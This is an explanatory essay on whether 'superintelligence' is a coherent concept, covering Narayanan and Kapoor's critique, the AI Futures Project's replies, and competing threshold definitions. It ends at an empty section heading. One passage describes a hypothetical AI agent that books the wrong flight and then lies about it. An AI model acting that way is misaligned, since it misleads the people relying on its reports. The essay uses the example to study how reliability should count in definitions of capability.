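# Forecasters' replies to the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent concept

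## The claim and the people who answered it

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that far surpasses humans at thinking. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that the concept, as people usually understand it, is incoherent. Forecasters who expect such an AI within years replied that the word has a workable meaning, roughly "better than the best people at the tasks that matter", and that fast, copyable AI would change the world even if intelligence has no single scale. The disagreement is partly about what the word means and partly about what sort of AI could exist, and these questions are easy to confuse.

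### Two publications in April 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor were known for *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter and book about inflated claims for AI, when the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades and with people in control throughout. They recommend that control as well as predict it. They expect the effects to be gradual because someone has to turn a new AI method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms, laws and habits have to change around it, and each of these steps can only happen so fast. One of their precedents is the electric dynamo. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electrification barely showed in the productivity statistics,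 because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line.

*AI 2027* had come out about two weeks earlier, by coincidence. It is the work of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. His colleagues in the dispute are Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The scenario goes month by month. Kokotajlo summarized it on the podcast Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). AI takes over the coding at a leading company, and research there speeds up until the company has AI that can do the entire research process. Research then speeds up again and produces superintelligence. All this happens in 2027, mostly out of public view inside the company, while the economy outside looks much as it did in 2025,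 and the new factories are built in 2028.

The AI 2027 scenario was on the fast side of what the group expected. When it appeared, three of the forecasters had median dates for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland and Larsen). These dates are given in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which members of both camps wrote together.

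### The usual conception

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the standard source for the usual conception of superintelligence. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines it as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans at thinking in virtually all domains of interest. The definition is deliberately general, leaving open how a superintelligence would work, how anyone would build it and what goals it would have. It also doesn't specify how much "greatly" is, which domains are of interest and to whom, or whether the humans in the comparison have pencil and paper, a search engine or an AI of their own.

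The definition compares performance domain by domain and does not include a scale of intelligence. The scale comes from a picture that often accompanies the definition, in which species are placed along a single line and AI shoots off the far end. Narayanan and Kapoor redraw that picture to criticise it, and some of their criticisms apply much more to the picture than to the definition.

Bostrom's conception is still current. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) summarizes what many people in AI safety now believe, and describes superintelligence as far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The word has also picked up an unrelated use. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) describes how President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial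 intelligence". Superintelligence in that sense already exists, but nobody in this dispute uses the word that way.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote

The introduction to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions "superintelligent" AI and adds in a parenthesis that its authors view it as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The second part of the essay gives three reasons.

One is about measurement. They write that intelligence is "not well defined, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale", especially when comparing species. If that is right, the line in the picture does not exist, and asking how far along it an AI might get makes no sense.

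Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on their objection about power, the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that power determines how AI affects the world, so intelligence is the wrong property to study. People today differ little in biology from their remote ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. In a sense, they say, modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with humans without technology. They then divide the vague word "intelligence" into capability, meaning what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power, which also depends on permissions and resources. The fear of superintelligence can then be stated without mentioning intelligence, as a fear that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable and that this will lead to a loss of control.

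Their other objection is that there is no useful sense of the word in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI", since people have always absorbed their tools into their own abilities. They grant that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks reward fast calculation as chess does. They expect AI to gain no meaningful lead over trained people, particularly teams with simple software, in forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or in persuading people to act against their own interest.

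### Meaningless, impossible or unhelpful

Calling a concept meaningless means saying that its words don't determine what would count as an instance, as with "north of the North Pole." A thing can be called impossible even when its description is clear, if nothing could fit that description. Euclid could prove that there is no largest prime number because "the largest prime number" has a clear meaning. A word can also be clear and apply to many things but still be a poor one to think with. "Vegetable" is very useful in cooking but hardly any use in botany, because it groups together roots, leaves and fruits that have little in common as parts of plants.

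A definition that specifies what observers should look for is enough to answer the charge that "superintelligence" is meaningless, but not the claim that superintelligence is impossible. Answering that claim requires evidence about where the limits of performance lie. Defending the word as useful requires showing that it helps people predict or decide something that "capability" and "power" leave unclear.

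All three complaints are in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The remark about one-dimensional scales and the statement that human intelligence "cannot be coherently placed on a spectrum" are charges of meaninglessness. The passage on power is a complaint about usefulness. It calls the concepts slippery, says that relying on them has clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI, and says that things become much clearer without them. A reader could accept this advice about vocabulary and still believe that AI will one day outperform people at everything. The predictions about elections and persuasion come close to a claim of impossibility, and they can only be true or false if "AI outperforms people at this task" means something. The sentence about people acting with the help of AI falls between the complaints about usefulness and impossibility. It is worded as a point about useful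 senses of a term, but much of its support comes from the prediction that people with AI will keep up.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and the world they describe has AI far more advanced than that of 2025. On Bankless, Narayanan said he expects AI to be superhuman on some individual dimensions, as it already is in chess. In the policy part of the essay, they list "potentially uncontrollable superintelligence" alongside normal technology as one of two futures that policymakers have to consider. Policymakers couldn't hedge against the first future if the concept were meaningless, so either Narayanan and Kapoor are borrowing their opponents' vocabulary there, which seems likely enough, or "incoherent" was too strong.

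Narayanan and Kapoor have worded the point differently at other times. In Undark's November 2024 podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, Narayanan said of his group's unpublished work that "superintelligence already presumes a loss of control". On that definition, a system under firm outside constraints would not be superintelligent however able it was, so superintelligence would be meaningful and possible, but avoidable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. This is more careful than the essay's claim, because it allows for definitions on which the word makes sense and only the possibility of superintelligence is in doubt. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, ends with a vision of human/AI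 "co-superintelligence". That term fits his view that the intelligence worth talking about belongs to people and AI together, but it is harder to square with the view that "superintelligence" has no meaning.

The essay is most likely to be quoted for calling superintelligence incoherent, but that is probably its least well supported claim. Its complaint that the concept isn't useful and its prediction about limits are better developed, and a good definition of superintelligence would not refute them.

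### The exchange, 2024 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had argued on the Undark podcast before either publication. They took AGI to mean AI able to do every economically valuable task. Kokotajlo gave even odds that someone would have it by the end of 2027, while Narayanan gave at most 1 percent for 2029 or 2030. Kokotajlo also described superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks, an early form of the performance-based definition the forecasters have used since.

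After April 2025, members of the two camps debated one on one. Lifland was due to debate Kapoor on 6 May at an online event held by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie's announcement, *Live Debate*, described it as partly a dispute about whether treating AI as humanlike distorts public understanding. Kokotajlo also debated Kapoor. On the 4 June episode of Bankless, Narayanan disputed "the whole premise of superintelligence", and Kokotajlo pressed him with a definition. In July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, where the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

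The forecasters' written reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, dates from the summer of 2025. It addresses six theses from the essay, including that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The reply puts these two charges under one heading but answers them separately. The forecasters answer the charge of meaninglessness mainly with a parody, a paper purporting to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. On impossibility, they argue that nobody has given a reason why performance should be capped exactly at the level of the best humans.

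Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their guide of 9 September 2025 but declined to answer point by point. They attributed the reply to Alexander and thought it mostly failed to address their argument. He had argued that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to have given humans the best possible forecasting skills. Narayanan and Kapoor had never thought of human ability as fixed by biology, and they counted better polling data, training and AI itself among the things that raise it. They said moderated conversations had worked better than rebuttals.

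The joint article, which Carlini first drafted, followed on 12 November 2025. Kapoor and colleagues mostly avoid the word "superintelligence" in it. They write instead of "strong AGI", AI that does virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and mention that others call this superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if such AI were developed and deployed within a decade, things "would not be normal at all". They did not expect this to happen, and they insisted that strong AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, so no company could produce it in the lab alone. But they could not have agreed on its effects without knowing roughly what it was, so the concept was no longer being treated as meaningless, at least under this definition.

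The two camps met again in 2026, when Kapoor and Kokotajlo appeared together in San Francisco for The New York Times' *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 3* (2026), an episode published on 19 June. Kapoor still expected AI to spread through society like a normal technology, while Kokotajlo expected an unprecedented acceleration soon. Narayanan has since applied the complaint about usefulness to regulation. Commenting on a chart in which Anthropic tracks the automation of its own research, he argued that regulators would do better to target closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people in the process, than to target superintelligence.

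### Whether the point is a crux

In their reply, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project say they are unsure how much the conclusion depends on this part of the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor end up discussing dangerously capable AI anyway. They think the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and they expected this to begin within two to ten years. Even if superintelligence were impossible, they add, people would still have to deal with minds as able as the brightest humans, many times faster and available in any number of copies.

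Narayanan and Kapoor say little about self-improvement because they think bottlenecks outside the AI would keep it from leading to superintelligence. But in the guide they list the incoherence or impossibility of superintelligence among the few basic premises of both their economic and their safety arguments. The claim therefore matters more to them than to the forecasters who answered it. A forecaster who refuted it completely would still have to show that the bottlenecks can be overcome.

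## Why a vague concept can still be useful

The forecasters answered Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with a parody written eight years earlier. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, gives seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Each is a familiar argument against superintelligence, with "large" in place of "intelligent". Machines larger than humans exist, so the reasoning must be flawed, and the original arguments may have the same flaw.

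### Seven proofs that machines cannot be large

The argument closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns the phrase "human-level largeness". Garfinkel and colleagues ask whether a machine reaches it by matching the average person's height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height. The possible measures are endless, and people who talk about supersized machines don't have a particular one in mind. On this argument, any future machine will be larger than humans by some measures and smaller by others, as machines are today. A footnote adds that lamp posts do seem to be larger than people, but only in a narrow dimension. If "largeness" is replaced with "intelligence", this is Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about measurement, and the lamp posts are chess computers.

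Two more of the arguments are about what people can add to themselves. The first is that humans have "universal largeness", because anyone who wants to be taller can stand on a chair, anyone who wants to be wider can put on a thick sweater, and people climbing on each other have reached heights of 12 metres. The second is that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together, so Garfinkel and colleagues suggest that researchers look into stilts. Although these jokes date from 2017, they fit the Knight First Amendment Institute essay surprisingly well. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss tools under the heading "Human ability is not constrained by biology", and they deny that AI could usefully count as more intelligent than people acting with its help. The stilts joke also shows that comparing a machine only with the same machine plus a person gives no information about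 the machine, because the machine can't come out larger, whatever its size.

The other four arguments have different targets. One is that nobody will ever build anything bigger than an adult human because nobody fully understands how a fertilised egg becomes one (the argument it parodies is about the brain). Another is that the belief in large machines must be false because it evolved from our ancestors' well-founded fear of larger rivals. A third is that machines might be physically large but could never be "living large", which stands in for the claim that they could never be conscious. The last combines quantum mechanics with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, and leaves out the remaining details as too dense to include. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on none of these, so only about half of the parody applies to them.

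### The same objection in earnest

Twenty-four days after the date on the parody, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made the argument about measures seriously. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) blamed the fear of superhuman AI on a picture of intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels, and named Bostrom's book as a source of that picture. The copy on his site, The Technium, titled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, lists five "heresies", including that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a squirrel, a cat and a gorilla. Nobody has evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and Kelly expects AI to surpass people in many ways like this, without any single system being better at everything. He also attacks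 "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He says that thinking won't reveal how cells age unless someone also does the experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor later emphasized both points.

Kelly's animals suit his purpose because they are all fairly clever, and most are clever at different things. A gorilla, a cat and a flatworm would be easier to rank by intelligence. Kelly himself writes that the squirrel's memory comes bundled with other modes of thought that are "dim compared to ours". He needs to avoid that kind of comparison, at least if he wants to argue that the whole concept is meaningless.

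The computer scientist Stuart Russell used chimpanzees to answer Kelly in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. Kelly's argument would therefore imply that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell calls cold comfort to animals that survive only because people allow it. He says a machine might exceed humans on every relevant dimension, but his reply doesn't depend on that. Scott Alexander quoted the passage in his 2020 Slate Star Codex review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, five years before he and his colleagues answered Narayanan and Kapoor.

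### Mozart and the tree shrew

The AI Futures Project calls the supersized-machines paper its favourite response and adds some puzzles of its own. Is a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide larger than a human? If size is measured by weight, does a hot air balloon have negative size? If it is measured by mass, how large is a black hole a millimetre across with the mass of a planet? The forecasters leave these puzzles unsolved. They say the puzzles matter only in a few edge cases, and that a sensible person will still say with confidence that a jumbo jet is larger than a human.

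The forecasters then say the same about minds. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody who ignored this could predict much about Mozart or the shrew. If the world had only ever contained tree shrews and Mozart was due in a few years, the shrews would do well to discuss it, and they would naturally say "this will be more intelligent." The forecasters think AI could become so much smarter than people that arguing over the exact sense in which it was smarter would be as pointless as it is for Mozart and the shrew. Their example is Agent-5, the most advanced AI in their scenario.

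The general argument is that borderline cases do not make clear cases unclear. No particular second separates dusk from night, yet midnight is dark. A critic who lists pairs that nobody can rank has shown that some comparisons of intelligence have no answer. To show that "more intelligent" is meaningless, the critic would have to show that no such comparison has an answer, but a human is clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

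If this is right, vagueness is a bigger problem for the term "human-level AI" than for "superintelligence". To call an AI human-level, we have to judge whether two very different sets of abilities match, which is the Mozart and Einstein problem. Superintelligence, in the sense of being "far more intelligent than any human", requires only a large gap, and people can often recognise a large gap without agreeing how to measure it. But without a sharp line where superintelligence begins, there is no exact date on which it arrives, so anyone who wants to forecast the date has to choose where to draw the line.

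### Vague or incoherent

Philosophical work on comparisons of this kind strengthens the reply, although neither Garfinkel's group nor the forecasters use it. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden examine words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "large" (a large city may have many people or cover a lot of ground). Whether one person is healthier than another depends on several dimensions and on how these combine into an overall ranking. Context usually rules out some ways of combining them and leaves others open. A comparison is determinately true if it is true under every remaining way of combining them, determinately false if it is false under every one, and otherwise indeterminate.

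Suppose, using invented numbers, that intelligence had two dimensions, memory and reasoning, and that a human scored 5 and 9 while a chimpanzee scored 6 and 1. If memory has a weight of *w* and reasoning has a weight of 1 − *w*, the human's total is 9 − 4*w* and the chimpanzee's is 1 + 5*w*, so the human is ahead whenever *w* is below 8/9. If nobody could reasonably give memory more than 80 percent of the weight, the human is definitely more intelligent, even though the chimpanzee has the higher memory score and no single value of *w* is correct. A second human who scored 9 and 5 would rank above or below the first depending on the weight, so there would be no answer to which of the two is more intelligent.

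D'Ambrosio and Hedden also give "incoherent" a precise meaning. A comparative word is vague if several ways of combining its dimensions are acceptable, sharp if exactly one is, and incoherent if none is. When a word is incoherent, people can compare things only in one respect at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that intelligence has many dimensions and no agreed scale. One would expect that of a vague word, so it doesn't show that the word is incoherent.

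A better argument for incoherence, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not make, comes from a theorem about combining individuals' preferences that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The argument treats each ability as a voter who ranks the candidates by that ability. Arrow showed that, with three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a complete and consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous verdicts, it ranks any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, and it lets no single voter dictate the result. The theorem assumes that the voters' rankings show only the order of the candidates, not how far apart they are. If the same is true of rankings by ability, no rule for ranking overall intelligence can meet all these conditions.

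D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that most everyday adjectives are in this position, since people regularly use them successfully. They see two good ways to avoid the problem. One is to allow an overall ranking that leaves some pairs unranked or isn't fully consistent. The other is to hold that distances along a dimension are meaningful, or that at least some comparisons between dimensions are. The toy case depends on distances, because it needs the chimpanzee's small lead in memory to count for less than its large deficit in reasoning. Someone who thinks a lead in one ability can't be compared with a deficit in another will accept only the comparisons in which one side is at least as good at everything. Mozart probably passes even that test against a tree shrew, if it covers only thinking and not smell or climbing. It would be much harder for an AI to pass it against people.

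In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) also uses Mozart, asking whether he was more creative than Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but they don't seem exactly equal either. Similarly, if a career in law and a career in philosophy were exactly equally good, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay would make law the better career, but it doesn't seem to. Many philosophers conclude that such things can't be compared at all. Chang then introduces Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. He is clearly less creative than Mozart, even though one sculpts and the other composes, so a difference in kind can't by itself prevent a comparison. If Talentlessi improved in tiny steps, he would eventually be as creative as Michelangelo, and Chang finds it hard to believe that any one step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are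 comparable, and calls them "on a par".

That last step is controversial. It resembles the paradox in which removing one grain at a time seems never to destroy a heap of sand, and *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) asks whether the two are the same. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are inclined to attribute hard comparisons to vagueness. The forecasters don't have to settle this, because they only need the comparison between Talentlessi and Mozart, and Talentlessi is worse on either view. But he also seems to be worse in every respect that matters to creativity, so nobody has to weigh one respect against another. An AI that outclassed every mathematician but failed at an errand any adult could run would be harder to judge.

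Chang also says that nobody is simply better than anyone else, only better in some respect, such as chess, spelling or creativity. That respect may be just a list of relevant considerations, but the list must stay the same throughout the comparison. This counts against imprecise claims on both sides. "Smarter than humans" is incomplete until someone supplies the list, and Bostrom's "domains of interest" doesn't specify it.

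### Where the comparison with size fails

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's reply called the analogy with size "completely inapt". The reader wrote that size consists of length, width and depth, and everyone agrees that a thing ahead on all three is larger, which is common among ordinary creatures and objects. Intelligence, the reader argued, would need many more dimensions, people would never agree that the list was complete, and it would be hard to find two healthy adults where one was ahead on every dimension. This is a good objection to treating intelligence as a measured quantity, but a weaker one to the tree shrew example, because the forecasters admit they can't rank pairs like two healthy adults.

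Clear cases for one word don't guarantee clear cases for another. A Boeing 747 is obviously larger than a cucumber, but Kelly doubts that anyone can say which is more complex. So the parody can't show on its own that "intelligent" works like "large". The evidence for that has to come from the tree shrew comparison, which applies only to creatures with a very wide gap between them. Still, it is hard to discuss minds without some comparisons of this sort. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), who want to drop the term "superintelligence" altogether, say in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

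The same reader also asked whether intelligence has as much room to grow as size has. The joke about large machines works because trains and jets already exist. Nobody in 2017 could point to a machine that was to humans as Mozart was to a tree shrew, and a description of one can be meaningful even if no such machine ever exists. Garfinkel and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose to prove supersized machines impossible because many of the academics who worry about them already accept that they are unlikely to arrive soon, and argue only that distant or improbable events are worth preparing for. That fairly described many people in 2017, but it doesn't fit forecasters who expect superintelligence within years, and the parody doesn't support their dates. Even size may be a less encouraging precedent than it looks, since, as another reader noted, the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* is not vastly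 bigger than the *Titanic*.

Another weakness of the comparison between species is that the gap between Mozart's abilities and a tree shrew's comes partly from his brain and partly from centuries of other people's work. He had a language, musical notation, a keyboard and a father who taught him. The brain matters, since a tree shrew could not have learned to compose with the same advantages. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that our remote ancestors had much the same brains and could do far less. Similarly, Russell's chimpanzees are in danger mainly from humans with guns and chainsaws, which also depend on earlier people's work. The step from shrew to Mozart is therefore a poor guide to how much difference a better mind would make by itself. AI systems also learn from the written record of human culture, so they begin with much of what separated Mozart from his remote ancestors. It is unclear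 whether another step of that size remains.

The forecasters say that people who avoid the word "superintelligence" will predict badly. A summary word is most useful when the details are unknown, as they are for an AI that nobody has built, because it lets people guess at abilities they haven't tested. These guesses are reliable only to the extent that abilities tend to go together, which the forecasters suggest in a footnote may be true of language models as it is of people. But "much more capable than people at nearly everything" would support the same guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept the word "capability". They prefer "capability" and "power" to "superintelligence", but those words also cover many dimensions, so they would have to give them up too if having many dimensions made a concept incoherent.

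Their main reason for preferring "power" is that it determines the effects of AI, and none of the seven arguments parodies this reason. The forecasters quote the passage that gives it, but respond only with a joking question about whether people care more that machines can augment human size. A parody would be hard to write, because it makes sense to say that a machine's size matters less than what it can do to the people around it. A jumbo jet is larger than a human, but it is harmless while it stands empty at the gate.

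## Defining superintelligence by performance on tasks

The forecasters' main reply is to define superintelligence without using a scale of intelligence. Their definition requires only a list of tasks and a way to tell who did each one better. In his June 2025 debate with Narayanan on Bankless, Kokotajlo defined a superintelligence as an artificial agent that is better than the best humans at every important or relevant cognitive task. The margin can be tiny. He said that even if it were impossible to write more than slightly better than the best human writers, an AI that reached that limit would still count, as long as it also beat the best people at everything else on the list.

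Narayanan later said he wouldn't call AI superintelligent for slightly outperforming humans at most tasks. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant outperforming the best humans at all the relevant tasks. He counted operating autonomously in the world among these tasks, which includes learning along the way and doing whatever it takes to reach a goal. By this definition, a system that answered questions better than any expert but needed a person to decide what to do next would not be superintelligent.

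This bar is higher than "slightly better" suggests, because the best humans are different people for different tasks. An AI has to beat the chess champion at chess, the best tax lawyer at tax law, and so on, and no single human could match all of these experts.

### Several thresholds under similar names

The forecasters' definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) has changed over time. In the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied AI 2027 in April 2025, ASI meant AI "vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task". By December, in their *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of when AI will reach various milestones, they had replaced "vastly" with a number and "every" with "virtually all". The model also has a lower milestone called TED-AI, for "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", which the forecasters call "AGI" in their *Q1 2026 timelines update*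 (2026). Strong AGI, the term they agreed on with Narayanan and Kapoor in November 2025, must learn, adapt, generalize to new situations, act on its own and coordinate with copies of itself at least as well as top humans do.

| Term | Source | Tasks | Margin over the best humans | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Kokotajlo on Bankless | Every important or relevant cognitive task | Any, however small | No condition |
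| Strong AGI | Kapoor and colleagues | Virtually everything humans can do | None needed | Faster and cheaper than people |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None needed | A limit on computing power |
| ASI | AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between the median professional and the best humans | No separate condition |

An AI that exactly tied with the top experts at everything would be a TED-AI, but Kokotajlo's definition would exclude it. If it also worked slowly and cost more than a human expert, it would not be strong AGI either. An AI that beat the best people at everything by a hair would be a superintelligence in Kokotajlo's sense and still fall far short of ASI. A forecast of "superintelligence by 2030" could therefore mean quite different things, even coming from the same group. (None of them applies to the US administration's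 "Super Intelligence", its name for all AI since September 2026.)

The forecasters also define "virtually all" in the model's footnotes. They imagine dropping the AI into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It is a TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95 percent of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It need only be able to do any tenth of these jobs at a time, using half of the country's computing power for AI.

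The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the same term with different conditions. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* requires the AI to strictly dominate top experts at virtually all remote work, run at least twice as fast, and cost no more than five times as much. Greenblatt introduced the term to mark the point where human cognitive labour is totally obsolete. A commenter pointed out that human labour wouldn't be obsolete wherever people were still five times cheaper. Greenblatt has since clarified that he means AI that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert, leaving aside experience very specific to the job. This definition needs no list of tasks, because the employer decides how much each task matters, but it makes the threshold depend on wages and computing costs.

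### Why dominance needs no single scale

Suppose an AI and the best humans each have a score on every task in a list. The AI dominates if its score is at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. If each task gets a positive weight, as memory and reasoning did in the comparison of the human with the chimpanzee, the AI's overall lead is

*w*₁(*a*₁ − *h*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *h*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*a*ₙ − *h*ₙ),

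where *a* is the AI's score on a task, *h* is the best human's and *w* is the task's weight. If the AI dominates, none of these terms is negative and at least one is positive, so the AI comes out ahead whatever the weights are. The same holds for any other formula in which doing better at a task always raises the total.

Here is an invented example with three tasks and two AI systems, A and B.

| Task | Best human | System A | System B |
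|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 90 | 92 | 99 |
| Planning | 80 | 81 | 95 |
| Law | 70 | 75 | 40 |

System A leads by 2, 1 and 5 points. If the weights add up to 1, its overall lead is a weighted average of those numbers, so it lies between 1 and 5. People who disagree about which abilities make up intelligence will still agree that system A is ahead, provided they think all three count for something. They also don't have to agree on how far apart two scores are, because A would still be ahead if someone stretched the research scale so that each point above 90 counted as ten.

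Dominance corresponds to a unanimous vote, so it avoids the difficulty that Arrow's theorem raises, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including system B and the best humans. With equal weights, B averages 78 and the humans 80. If law has a weight of *w* and the other two tasks share the rest equally, B's lead is 12 − 42*w*, so B is ahead only when law carries less than two-sevenths of the weight. GPT-5 also had a jagged profile. On a test of ten abilities that Todd describes in *Do we already have AGI?*, it came near human level in mathematics and writing but was far below it in memory and vision.

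By Kokotajlo's definition, A is superintelligent and B is not, although B is far better at research and planning. Anyone worried about what AI might do would probably worry more about B. The definition gives the claim "this AI surpasses people" a clear meaning without a scale, but it excludes systems that might matter a great deal.

It also means that a real superintelligence is unlikely to be only "slightly better at everything". If B improved only at law, it would begin to dominate once it scored 70, when it would already lead by 9 points in research and 15 in planning. Lifland made a similar point about programming in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast. He said that by the time an AI can fully replace a human, it is probably much better than humans at most tasks.

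The argument from dominance assumes that somebody can tell who did better at each task. That is doubtful for writing, Narayanan's favourite example. He said on Bankless that one limit on human writing is that people can't agree on what good writing is. If competent judges disagree about whether an AI's novel is better than the best human novel, "better at writing" has the same problem as "more intelligent". One could split writing into narrower tasks, such as clear instructions, funny dialogue and persuasive letters, but each new task is another chance for the AI to fall behind. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of being ahead on any one task, and the chances were independent (which they wouldn't be), it would have a 97 percent chance of being ahead on every task in a list of 3, but only a 37 percent chance in a list of 100.

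Whether an AI is better than humans at a task also depends on whether the score reflects its average performance or its worst mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of asking an AI to book a flight to Paris. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure, but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident and then lie about it. An AI could do better than the agent on average and still make far worse mistakes. The joint definition of strong AGI addresses this by requiring the AI to match top humans in reliability as well.

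### What "twice the gap" amounts to

Unlike dominance, which depends only on who is ahead, the ASI milestone depends on the size of the lead. This brings back the problem of scales, but within each task instead of across all tasks.

Kokotajlo suggested on Bankless that in many fields, most people work at about the speed of an ordinary professional, some very good people take half the time, and the best in the world take perhaps a quarter. If the median professional finishes one project a week and the best finishes four, how many would an ASI have to finish?

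Suppose the median person finishes 1 project a week and the best person finishes 4. On an ordinary scale, the gap is 3 projects, so a threshold twice that gap above the best person is 4 + 6 = 10. On a ratio scale, the best person does 4 times as much as the median, so the threshold is two more multiplications by 4, or 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Both are natural ways to read "twice the gap". An AI that finished 20 projects a week would be an ASI on the first reading but fall far short on the second.

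The ordinary scale gives even stranger results if performance is measured in days per project. In a five-day week, the median professional takes 5 days per project and the best takes 1.25, a gap of 3.75 days. An ASI would have to beat the best professional by twice that gap, or 7.5 days, which means finishing each project 6.25 days before starting it. The ratio scale at least gives the same answer in both units.

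The forecasters use neither scale directly. In a footnote about AI researchers, which they later apply to ASI, they imagine drawing endlessly many people from the process that produced the real population, for instance by sampling parallel Earths. They find the percentage of these people that the AI outperforms. They then convert that percentage into standard deviations above the median, using the bell curve, on which someone 2 standard deviations up is ahead of about 98 percent of people. Their condition is

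*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)],

where *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median. The median person is at zero by definition, so the AI has to be three times as many standard deviations up as the top human.

Percentages of people don't change with the unit, so this avoids the problem of a project that finishes before it starts. But nobody can observe performance at the threshold. If the top human is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, the ASI has to be at 9.3, which corresponds to roughly one person in 10²⁰. The number of projects such a person would finish depends on the assumed distribution of talent. As before, the answer is 10 if weekly output follows a bell curve and 64 if the logarithm of output does. The plain bell curve can't be right in this example, because it would have about 15 percent of professionals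 finishing fewer than zero projects, so something nearer 64 is more plausible. Kokotajlo guessed in the debate that superintelligences might transform an economy three to five times faster than the best human efforts, which here would mean 12 to 20 projects. That is lower than 64, but he wasn't contradicting himself, because he was using his weaker definition at the time.

The "median professional" is also hypothetical. The forecasters mean the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job. This sensibly keeps the threshold from depending on how many people a profession attracts and how good they are, but it makes a large difference to the result. If this median trainee completed only half a project a week, the threshold on the ratio scale would rise from 64 to 256.

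Nobody could make the observation that the ASI milestone requires, even though the milestone looks like an operational definition. The forecasters admit that their model calculates its milestones for general ability very roughly. They needed some number for "much better", and theirs is less arbitrary than most, but nobody could use it to determine whether a particular system has reached the milestone.

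### Ceilings on performance

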